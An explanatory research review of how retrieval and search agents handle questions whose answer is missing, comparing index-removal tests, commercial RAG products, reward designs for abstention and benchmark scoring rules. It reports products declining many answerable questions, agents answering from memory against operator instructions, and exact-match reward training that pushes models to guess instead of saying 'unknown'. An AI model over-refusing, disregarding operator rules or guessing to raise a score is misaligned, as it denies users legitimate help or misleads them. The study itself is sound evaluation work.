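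All 25 models scored lower on Good Refusal F1 than they would have by refusing everything. To discourage that strategy, Song and colleagues average Good Refusal F1 with a similar measure of how well the model uses sufficient evidence, then multiply the result by the share of runs with sufficient evidence. According to the appendix to *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the multiplication stops a model from raising its score by searching very little and refusing nearly everything. It does stop this, but a model can still search thoroughly and then refuse everything. By the published formula, 15 of the 25 models would have raised their combined score this way, and Tongyi-DeepResearch's would have gone from 4.2% to 17.0% without a single correct answer.

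A model can also score well on this measure by ending its search too soon. The appendix describes models that found Kane's brother, Chad, but didn't open Chad's page and answered that the information wasn't available. Because they lacked the evidence at that point, the refusal counts as good, and the mistake shows up only as a lower share of runs with sufficient evidence.

Poor use of evidence was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than poor refusal. About 69 of its roughly 96 wrong answers came in runs with sufficient evidence. To find out why, Song and colleagues gave models only the relevant pages they had opened, without the rest of the search history. If a model could then answer, the rest of the history had probably misled it. If it still failed, it hadn't been able to combine the pages with facts it could recall when asked about them separately. Across all the models, this failure to combine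 information was more common by about 10 percentage points.

Song and colleagues also built a system that links every claim in a proposed answer to a stored piece of evidence and has another agent check it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, the system raised correct answers from 20.0% to 25.0%. Good Refusal F1 stayed at about 18%, although its rules require it to refuse when the check is incomplete.

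## Tests that remove the answer from the documents

Other tests start with an ordinary question and remove its answer from the index. The tester knows the answer and can recognize a correct response, which has to come from the model's memory because no search could have found it.

*Know Or Not* (2025) describes an early version of this test for chatbots that explain public policy in Singapore. The test generates questions from policy documents, withholds the information needed to answer each one, and checks whether the chatbot abstains. Later studies apply the idea to search agents and commercial products. They all treat an invented answer as bad, but they differ on whether a correct answer from memory is good.

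### Making a hole in the index

Chandradevan and colleagues call a missing answer an index hole. Their agents search 21 million Wikipedia passages by keyword, and the questions come from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles. To be sure that each hole is real, they filtered the questions in several steps:

1. They dropped questions whose answer is yes, no, a number, a year or a very short or long phrase, since a text search can't reliably tell whether such an answer is gone.
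2. They dropped answers that appear in more than 2,000 passages, because removing all of those would damage the rest of the index.
3. They kept a question only if a search for it returned a supporting passage containing the answer among the top 20 results.
4. They removed the supporting articles and dropped the question if any of the next 50 results still contained the answer.

Of 2,837 Natural Questions items, 257 survived. So did 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA items, from which they sampled 300.

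Hiding the supporting articles removes about 30 passages per question. The rule that also hides any other passage containing the answer took effect in 27% of searches, most often with Claude models, which tended to search for the answer they already suspected. A scan of the 266,969 passages that agents saw in these runs found none containing the answer.

The filtering also makes the questions unusual, because they concern facts that are easy to find on Wikipedia. A large model is more likely to remember these facts than the contents of a company's files.

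### Invented answers and remembered ones

The table shows how six agents responded when the answer was missing. Values are percentages averaged over the two question sets. In the first three columns, the search tool works normally. In the last three, it returns no passages, only a short message saying that it found no reliable results and that the index may not contain the information.

| Agent | Abstained, normal tool | Wrong | Right from memory | Abstained, failure message | Wrong | Right from memory |
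|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 82 | 4 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 62 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 50 | 12 | 57 | 26 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 41 | 32 | 3 | 40 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 51 | 41 | 4 | 47 | 45 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 1 | 94 | 5 |

With the normal tool, every agent gave a wrong answer at least 41% of the time. About two-thirds of the wrong answers repeated a phrase from an irrelevant passage. Models made the same kind of mistake on SQuAD 2.0.

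The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because the automatic grader accepts only an exact form of the answer and marks some correct responses wrong. Some rows add up to well under 100% because some runs ended without an answer, including 29% of Sonnet 5.5's runs on Natural Questions. If some of those runs were refusals in the wrong format, Sonnet abstains more often than the table shows.

The failure message raised average abstention for the two Qwen3 models and Haiku from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. It hardly affected Sonnet and Opus, which kept answering from memory and got about 39% of the questions right. It didn't change the behavior of Search-R1 either, whose training never rewarded answering "unknown".

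### Wording and instructions

Chandradevan and colleagues tried five versions of the message. The table gives abstention rates on unanswerable questions, in percent. (The paper attributes its averages to two agents, but they match the results for all three in the first column.)

| What the tool returned | Average, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku | Qwen3-8B | Haiku, Natural Questions | Haiku, HotpotQA |
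|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal passages | 24.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| Normal passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| An empty list | 79.4 | 91.2 | 25.3 | 71.7 |
| A failure code | 79.5 | 89.7 | 25.3 | 74.0 |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7 | 94.0 | 34.2 | 80.3 |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5 | 96.8 | 69.6 | 91.7 |

Removing the passages affects the Qwen models far more than changing the wording does. Even an empty list makes them abstain more often, while a warning above the usual passages has almost no effect. This fits the finding that agents copy their wrong answers from the passages, since an empty result contains nothing to copy. On Natural Questions, an empty list alone was less effective for Haiku, and the explicit advice doubled its abstention rate.

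They also tried adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before the question. It told the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results lacked supporting evidence. With the normal tool, this raised the same three agents' average abstention only to 32.3%, and the paper concludes that abstention is 51 points higher with a message from the tool than with an instruction.

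This comparison favors the message, though, because the experimenters knew which answers were missing and triggered it on exactly those questions. An agent with only the instruction had to work out from the passages whether the answer was missing. The 51-point gap therefore mostly measures how much it helps to tell an agent that the index lacks the answer.

Sonnet and Opus abstained more often with the instruction than with the message, averaging 17.3% against 3.2%. One possible reason is that a model told only that the index may lack the fact can still answer from memory, whereas the instruction makes evidence in the results a condition for answering. Yet adding advice to answer "unknown" to the message raised abstention to only about 6% for both models, so the placement of the instruction may also matter. The study combined the message and the instruction only for the Qwen models, so it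 is unclear how Sonnet and Opus would respond to both together.

### Detecting a failed search

A real search tool would need a detector to trigger the message. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several. The one that needs the least computation uses the pattern of search scores to estimate whether the search succeeded. A reranker can report a failure when even the best passage scores poorly against the query. The detector that needs the most computation has a language model read every passage and discard those that couldn't support an answer.

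The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages, averaged over the two question sets. "Failures caught" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tool refused at least once, and "false refusals" is the share of answerable questions on which it did so.

| Detector | Failures caught | False refusals | Abstention | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
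| Search scores | 26.5 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Reranker, strict limit on false refusals | 32.5 | 5.2 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Reranker, looser limit | 53.7 | 9.8 | 45.1 | 30.2 |
| Language model | 66.1 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 28.7 |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 94.0 | 29.8 |

False refusals had little effect on Qwen3-8B, probably because it got about 70% of the answerable questions wrong anyway. They can do more harm to a more accurate agent. With the language-model detector, Haiku received at least one false refusal on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

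Half of the runs in this study were unanswerable. If an assistant instead received 1,000 questions and its documents lacked the answer to only 50, the looser reranker would correctly refuse about 27 of those and wrongly refuse about 93 of the other 950. More than three-quarters of its refusals would be wrong. An operator who expects few unanswerable questions would want a stricter detector, even though it misses most of them.

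The paper concludes that the detector, not the agent, is the bottleneck for agents that respond to the message. This fits the Qwen models, which usually search only once. Haiku searches about six times per HotpotQA question. The looser reranker refused at least once on 85% of the unanswerable ones, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 45.0%, compared with 80.3% when every search returned the message. A single refusal among several normal-looking results seems to have little effect, so a detector for such an agent has to be right on nearly every search.

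*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant with a similar signal, which a research group runs over its own collection of papers. Munin's search tools label their results, and one label means that the source wasn't found. The language model then decides whether to answer. When Fischer and colleagues withheld the paper behind a question, Munin running on Qwen models abstained on about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, it abstained on about eight in ten.

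These rates aren't directly comparable with the ones above, because they leave out questions that Munin got wrong when the paper was available. The study also has no version without the label, so the label's effect is unknown. Fischer and colleagues point out that the test works only with outside network access switched off. Otherwise, the assistant can fetch the missing paper from the web, and a correct answer then doesn't show that it failed to abstain or that it answered from memory.

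### Commercial products and a penalty of 4

Do Rosario and colleagues gave their 1,000 documents to three commercial RAG products and kept the 18 questions that the documents happened not to answer. They asked each product all 1,000 questions three times, so each product had 54 attempts at questions whose answers were missing.

A wrong answer loses 4 points. Any answer to one of the 18 questions also loses 4 points, because it counts as a violation even if it is correct. The last column of the table shows scores without that rule, with correct answers to the 18 questions credited like any others.

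| Product | Model | Right, % | Abstained, % | Violations | Violations that were correct | Average score | Average score, correct answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 0.2 | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6 | 11.1 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 0.767 | 0.777 |

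The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, the vendor with the lowest violation rate. They disclose this, publish their logs and rank their own product third by average score. They also hid from the judge models which product had produced each response. But they chose both the penalty and the rule about violations, and their company stands to gain from a test that rewards declining to answer, because its product often does so.

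The products also received different instructions. The OpenAI and Gemini products received a message telling them to rely on the documents and explaining how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, so its product never received the wording about declining. It still declined most often, which makes its low violation rate more impressive. Gemini answered 53 of 54 times despite the instruction. But each product ran on a different model, so the study can't show whether the model or the rest of the product caused the different results.

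The test used only 18 questions. Asking each one three times adds less information than the total of 54 suggests, because the products nearly always behaved the same way on each repeat. Treating the sample as 18 questions gives a 95% range of about 6% to 39% for CustomGPT.ai and 82% to 100% for Gemini, so the gap between these two is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is only one question.

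CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline about 10% of the questions that the documents did answer, 289 times in all. On the 18 questions that the documents did not cover, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers than Gemini but also 27 fewer right ones.

Of those 289 refusals, 89% carried no citations, which leads Do Rosario and colleagues to suggest that the product declines when its search finds nothing. The refusals could also explain the missing citations, because a reply that declines to answer has nothing to cite.

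The rule that penalizes correct answers from memory affects the ranking at high penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588. If correct answers from memory earned credit instead, Gemini would stay ahead, by about 0.698 to 0.665, and CustomGPT.ai would overtake it only at a penalty above about 13. The paper presents the change in ranking as a result of never abstaining, but at 9 points it depends on penalizing correct answers.

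Even without the special rule, Gemini would score better by declining every uncovered question if each wrong answer lost 4 points. Its 33 right and 20 wrong answers would earn 33 − 4 × 20 = −47 points, while declining would earn zero. At a penalty of 1, the same answers would earn 13 points. A firm that thinks one wrong answer cancels out four right ones can therefore object to Gemini answering these questions because of the errors alone.

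### Searching with the evidence removed

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a removal test on much harder questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each of which combines many obscure clues. BrowseComp-Plus also provides a fixed library of documents marked as helpful or unhelpful. The experimenters removed every helpful document and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. They compared six models searching the remaining documents with the same models answering closed-book, and gave credit if any of four attempts was right.

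Every model did worse when searching the depleted library than when answering closed-book. The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, with Kimi-K2.6 dropping from 25.5% to 2.3% and MiniMax M2.5 from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper attributes this to agents guessing an answer from memory, searching to confirm it, and losing their way when they find no confirmation. In a separate analysis, more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a document.

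The two conditions had different instructions, which could explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. Four of the six models received a search prompt that told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed this search prompt would have withheld the kind of guess that earned points closed-book. The other two models, both Kimi, had a different search prompt, and their scores fell about as much.

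The paper also doesn't report how many of the failed searches ended in abstention. An agent scored zero whether it said it couldn't find the answer or named the wrong person after reading a misleading document. The first response would count as a success in the other two studies. A fairer test would use the same instructions about guessing in both conditions and count abstentions separately.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and those that missed it only 2.2%. The paper treats the second figure as an upper limit on how often the agents could have answered from memory. The drop in Kimi-K2.6's score suggests that this inference is unreliable, because a model can answer a question correctly closed-book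 and still fail to answer it after an unsuccessful search.

### When a right answer from memory is a fault

Suppose a system can't find the father of Laertes in its documents but correctly answers "Polonius" anyway. Chandradevan and colleagues count this answer separately from abstentions and wrong answers, while do Rosario and colleagues deduct 4 points. *LiveBrowseComp* gives full credit and argues that a robust agent should "preserve a plausible answer" when its search finds no support.

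Two other studies also count it as a failure when a model loses a remembered answer. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures "parametric suppression", the share of questions a model answers correctly without documents but gets wrong once it searches. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o abandoned a correct remembered answer in 38% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 42%, even when the retrieved documents contained no planted errors. Training a system to improve on these measures could make it worse on the test with the 18 missing answers.

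A firm's objection to such answers assumes that the model also gives them when its memory is unreliable. The tests by do Rosario and colleagues didn't use private documents, as they acknowledge, but the existing results suggest that models aren't selective. With the normal search tool, Opus 5.5 answered 93% of the questions with missing evidence and got fewer than half of those answers right. If it answered only when its memory was reliable, it would have abstained much more often.

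Documents can also correct errors in a model's general knowledge. An insurer's current rules may differ from those in a model's training data, and someone who asks about the rules wants the current ones.

Discouraging answers from memory can remove more right answers than wrong ones. When the system prompt told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, its abstention rate rose by about 20 points. Right answers fell from 41% to 26%, while wrong ones fell only from 51% to 47%. If correct answers from memory count as correct, the instruction improves the score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4 times the credit for a right one. If every unsupported answer counts as a violation, the instruction is a clear improvement. It didn't lower Opus's accuracy on answerable questions, so whether it helps overall depends on how the lost answers are valued.

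It seems better to judge agents by whether they followed the operator's instructions than by correctness alone. The ordinary prompt in the index-hole study told agents to use the search tool but didn't forbid answers from memory, so it is hard to fault Opus for supplying a fact about *Hamlet*. When the prompt required evidence, Opus still answered 73% of the questions whose evidence was missing, which broke the instructions whether or not the answers were right. Gemini's 53 answers also broke its instructions, which told it to rely on the documents.

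A system could also disclose the source of its answer by replying that the documents don't name Laertes's father but that he is Polonius in Shakespeare's play, which would let a reader decide how far to trust the answer. None of the three tests gives separate credit for such a reply. The index-hole study calls for a final answer of a few words, the judge in *LiveBrowseComp* checks only whether the final answer matches, and the study of commercial products classifies every response as an attempt or an abstention.

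A benchmark can avoid the dispute by asking about facts that the model can't remember. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 questions that depend on events from the 90 days before it was built, and every model tested scored below 2% on them without tools. *DeclineCraft* uses a search index that ends in March 2025, and its unanswerable questions are about features of the video game *Minecraft* that the game's wiki documented only after that date. It accepts documents and memory equally as sources, so a question counts as unanswerable only when both lack the fact.

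Under that definition, a single search helped models abstain. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, correct abstention averaged 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Letting the model request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered correct abstention to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra rounds came with a prompt about whether the passages were sufficient, so the additional searching may not have caused the drop.

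*DeclineCraft* also shows that a strict documents-only rule can make models decline many answerable questions, as they did with the prompt from RefusalBench, which allows answers only from the supplied text. However, a test built on such recent facts can't measure whether a system uses its memory only when that memory is good enough.

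## Agents trained without credit for saying unknown

In the index-hole tests, Search-R1 abstained in only about 1% of runs even when the search tool reported finding nothing. The most likely reason is how Jin and colleagues trained it.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a question and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The score, or reward, was exact match, a metric SQuAD also uses, which is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Every training question had an answer, so "unknown" always scored 0.

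Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "unknown". It makes six attempts at a hard question. One is a lucky guess, three are wrong and two end in "unknown", so the average reward is 1/6. A common training method compares each attempt with this average. The lucky guess is 5/6 above it and the other five attempts are 1/6 below, so training makes the guess more likely and "unknown" less likely. "Unknown" can never score above the average because it earns 0. If all six attempts fail, they tie, and the model learns nothing from the question.

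Kalai and colleagues argued only by analogy that this incentive makes real models guess instead of abstaining. Training a model with this reward and counting its abstentions before and after tests the claim more directly.

### What exact-match training did to Qwen2.5-7B

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran that test in *EchoSpec* (not the Yang and colleagues who built CRAG). Each of their 1,114 test questions combines facts from several Wikipedia articles, and an agent can search up to four times. In the "deleted" version of a question, they hid the passage that states the answer, then repeatedly searched for and hid related passages that still revealed it. They told the model in the prompt that it could abstain.

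Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the deleted questions. After at most 100 steps of training with Search-R1's recipe, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. Qwen2.5-3B's abstention rate fell from 36% to 5%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate started at only 5% and fell to 3%.

The original 47% reflected little skill at noticing missing evidence. Every model Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it available. The training mostly removed a general reluctance to answer.

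The table shows the results on seven ordinary question sets and, in the last column, on the deleted questions. All figures are percentages. The rates of wrong answers and abstentions on the ordinary sets are estimated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 28.8 | 41 | 30 | 49.2 |
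| Qwen2.5-7B, exact-match training | 36.5 | 62 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Search-R1, its own prompt | 38.4 | 62 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Search-R1, prompt that allows abstention | 34.3 | 44 | 22 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EchoSpec training | 34.9 | 39 | 26 | 37.6 |

Exact-match training raised the share of right answers by about 8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20. It therefore improves the overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.4 times the credit for a right one.

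The released Search-R1 model can still abstain, as its two rows show. It almost never abstained with its own prompt, which doesn't mention the option. When the prompt allowed it, Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of the questions with their evidence deleted, but also on 30.2% of the same questions with the evidence available. The model in the second row had the option throughout its training and stopped using it. Search-R1 probably abstained rarely during training, so the reward had fewer abstentions to discourage. The claim in *EchoSpec* that such agents "lose their ability to abstain" is therefore too strong for Search-R1.

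### EchoSpec's reward

Rewarding exact match also encourages an agent to stop at the first passage that states an answer. Yang and colleagues exploited this by adding "echoes", pages that repeat one false claim in different words. One question was when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. The man is William Randolph Hearst, who did so in 1887, but eight added pages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 read some of them, stopped after one search and answered 1890. Across the test, eight echoes made 69% of Search-R1's previously correct answers wrong, compared with 59% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

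EchoSpec is a training method meant to fix both problems. The model first learns from 3,582 example runs by a larger model that received hints about which articles to look up. In 246 of these runs, the right response was to abstain. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

- 1 point for a right answer if the agent retrieved the passage that states it, or for abstaining when the evidence is deleted
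- 0.25 points for a right answer if the agent didn't retrieve that passage
- 0 points for abstaining when the evidence is available
- −0.1 points for anything else

A correct answer from memory to a deleted question falls under "anything else", so EchoSpec treats it as a fault, as do Rosario and colleagues do. The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the relevant passages. The bonus is the same whether the agent answers or abstains, so it encourages searching without favoring a guess.

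On a question known to be answerable, the penalty of 0.1 has little effect. By the *k*/(*k* + 1) rule, an agent that has the right passage should answer if it is at least 9% sure. Without the passage, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or 29%.

But the agent doesn't know whether the evidence has been deleted, and this matters more. If it hasn't found the passage and puts the chance of deletion at 20%, abstaining earns 0.2 points on average. Answering earns only 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, even if the agent is certain of its answer whenever the evidence hasn't been deleted.

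The experiments also suggest that credit for correct abstentions matters more than the penalty for wrong answers. After exact-match training, which gives no credit for abstaining, the model abstained on 1.4% of the deleted questions. In one series of training runs that did give credit, it abstained on 31% with no penalty and 45% with a penalty of 0.2. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions from 24.7% to 20.9%.

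With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted and on 27.8% of the same questions with the evidence available. This restored much of the lost abstention, but the 10-point gap is no larger than the largest gap among the earlier models. Llama 3.1 8B improved far more, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, though this result comes from a single training run.

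The benefit is clearer on the ordinary question sets. Compared with exact-match training, EchoSpec training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of right answers by about 2 points and its rate of wrong answers by about 22 points. A prompt that allows abstention achieves much of that gain without retraining. With this prompt, Search-R1 has nearly the same rate of right answers as after EchoSpec training, and its rate of wrong answers is about 5 points higher. But the prompt didn't help with echoes. Eight of them still overturned about two-thirds of Search-R1's right answers, compared with 29% after EchoSpec training.

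### Setting the reward by the difficulty of the question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give the model credit for abstaining and do not delete any evidence. Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The credit for answering "not enough information" depends on how hard the question is for the model.

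They first measure how often an earlier version of the model, which never abstains, gets each training question right. If that share is *p*, the basic credit for abstaining is

1 − *p*^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. The formula treats any *p* below 0.05 as 0.05, so that the model still attempts very hard questions.

Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7 points and answering earns 0.3 on average, so the model should abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so it should answer. The break-even value of *p* is 50% in the first case and about 25% in the second. During training, the program also lowers the credit if the model abstains more often than these estimates predict and raises it if the model abstains less often.

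AWA-RL's reward doesn't depend on whether the search found the answer, so a model that retrieves the right passage for a hard question and then abstains still earns credit. This teaches the model to recognize questions it tends to get wrong rather than to notice when evidence is missing.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions and tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that take several facts to answer. The table gives averages in percent for models that had first learned how to search by training on example runs.

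| Credit for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With γ = 0.2, the model's right answers fell by 2.3 points and its wrong answers by 15.7, or about seven fewer wrong answers for each right one lost. With the fixed credit, wrong answers fell by about as much but right answers fell by 6.4 points, so adjusting the credit for difficulty helped.

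Zhang and colleagues call γ = 0.2 the best setting because it has the highest RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. If *C*, *W* and *R* are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, the formula simplifies to

RA-F1 = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *R*/2).

A refusal adds half as much to the denominator of RA-F1 as a wrong answer does, so replacing a refusal with an answer raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current RA-F1. At the best reported RA-F1, 0.585, that threshold is only 29%. Under CRAG's rule, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, γ = 1 would score higher, 29.9 to 25.0.

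Even a small credit for abstention can also make a model abstain far too often. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the example runs and gave a fixed credit of 0.05, the model learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions. A proof in *EchoSpec* suggests why. The standard version of the training method divides the differences between attempts by their standard deviation. If a question has only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the credit, so 0.05 pushes the model toward abstaining as strongly as 0.9 would. This happens often early on because an untrained model fails most questions. Yang and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

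They also tested a released AWA-RL model on 507 of their deleted questions, and it never explicitly refused to answer. It gave a wrong answer on 26.8% and hit a length limit on 13.6%. On the other 59.6%, it used all four allowed searches and requested another. Doubling the search limit to eight raised abstention only to about 0.5%.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Even on ordinary questions, the released model abstained on only 0.2% to 1.1%, close to the 1.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for training with no credit and far below the 19.2% for γ = 0.2. The released version may differ from the one in the table, or the new setup may have made it abstain less. The test therefore doesn't show that the method fails, but there is also no good evidence that AWA-RL makes an agent abstain when the answer is missing.

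### Memory as a remedy without retraining

An operator who can't retrain a model can still give it notes from earlier attempts. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of doing this. The agent works through 200 practice questions, and the system condenses its attempts into summaries, general principles or step-by-step procedures. Before each new question, the agent receives up to two of these notes.

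The tests used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Like UAEval4RAG, they measured accuracy on the answerable questions and the rate of acceptable responses to the unanswerable ones. Averaged over the four methods and two question sets, memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses by 11.3 points and lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was 2.9 points and the loss was 2.5. By the formula used for FreshQA's premise check, memory improves DeepSeek's overall accuracy if more than 16% of questions are unanswerable, and Qwen's if more than 46% are.

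A fixed hint written by people had a larger effect than memory. On KUQ, a set written by crowdworkers, the hint raised DeepSeek's acceptable responses from 19.5% to 60.7% but lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 44.7%. On UAQFact, a set built from a database of facts, acceptable responses rose from 65.3% to 87.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.3% to 51.2%. Memory lowered accuracy less on UAQFact for each point gained in acceptable responses.

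The notes didn't transfer reliably between benchmarks. With DeepSeek, notes from UAQFact improved the combined score on KUQ by 2 to 3 points for three of the methods, but notes from KUQ lowered the score on UAQFact. Tan and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not agents like Search-R1, so it is unknown whether notes would restore abstention after exact-match training.

### Evaluations with a similar incentive

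Training an agent to abstain may not raise its scores on the tests used to compare search agents, because many of these tests have no questions where abstaining is correct.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the SeekBench benchmark to study how agents gather and use evidence. SeekBench deliberately excludes a question if an agent gets full credit for a speculative answer while a stronger model declines to answer and gives a good reason. For example, an agent that answers "John von Neumann" to "Who developed the CPU?" matches the reference answer, but GPT-4.1-mini replied that the retrieved text named several people and no single developer.

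Shao and colleagues explain that keeping such questions would reward superficial matching over careful reasoning. That is fair, since a lucky guess on one is little evidence of an agent's ability. But the filter also removes cases where declining was the better response. The alternative would be to keep these questions and give credit for declining.

SeekBench counts it as a fault when an agent answers without ever finding clear and sufficient evidence. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1, did this at a rate of 35.3%, compared with 63.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. This is compatible with the finding that such training discourages abstention, because an agent can lower its rate without saying "unknown", either by finding good evidence more often or by running out of turns before it answers.

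DiscoBench rewards agents for asking the user for help. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *When Search Agents Should Ask* because people often send search agents vague or mistaken requests. Its 211 questions contain 463 flawed steps, such as a description that fits several films. At each step, the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. If it asks the user a good question, it gets a clue that resolves the flaw.

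In a comparison of nine models, agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the flawed steps, versus 56.5% for those that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because agents that asked received a clue that made the step easier, and they chose when to ask. Still, it gives developers a strong reason to train agents to ask.

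The test gives agents no such reason to say "I don't know". One clue is always enough to resolve a flawed step, so every question has an answer, and the main score depends only on whether the final answer is right. A lucky guess at a flawed step also counts as a pass, so an agent that doesn't think to ask should guess, although a separate measure records that it missed the flaw.

The stated aim and the scoring conflict more directly in *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 900 research tasks, many of which ask for a complete list, such as every country that meets several conditions. Gupta and colleagues want agents to tell "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", because an agent has to know when its list is complete.

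On tasks with a single answer, a response that no answer exists is graded "fully incorrect", the same as a wrong answer. That grade is reasonable, because the tasks do have answers. But an agent that honestly reports an unsuccessful search also gets no credit, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent can tell an answer it failed to find from one that doesn't exist. In one example, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold the data, explained that it couldn't open the file and stopped. It would have scored no lower if it had invented a list. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent met the same obstacle, tried other sources and earned partial credit, so GPT-5 Pro gave up too early.

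Lists do carry a penalty for guessing, because Gupta and colleagues score them by F1, and a wrong item lowers precision. Suppose an agent has found three of four correct items, for an F1 of 0.86. Adding a fourth item raises the score to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.75 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score if the item is more than about 43% likely to be right. As with RA-F1, this threshold is half the current score. An agent that has found nothing has a score of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises its expected score.

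## How the benchmarks' scores and labels compare

A system's rank on these benchmarks depends partly on how they score abstentions and wrong answers. For example, suppose three systems each receive the same 100 questions, 50 answerable and 50 with a false premise. System A always answers, system B sometimes abstains by saying only "I don't know", and system C always abstains.

| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | False premise: answered | False premise: abstained |
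|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Every direct answer to a false-premise question is wrong, so A gives 60 wrong answers in all and B gives 12. The next table shows the same responses scored under seven rules.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the answerable questions alone | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 style: credit for right answers and for abstaining on unanswerable questions | 40% | 70% | 50% |
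| FreshQA style: credit for right answers and corrected premises | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| CRAG style: a wrong answer costs 1 point | −0.20 | +0.18 | 0 |
| A wrong answer costs 4 points | −2.00 | −0.18 | 0 |
| UAEval4RAG style: 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio | 56% | 66% | 30% |
| Abstention F1 | 0% | 74% | 67% |

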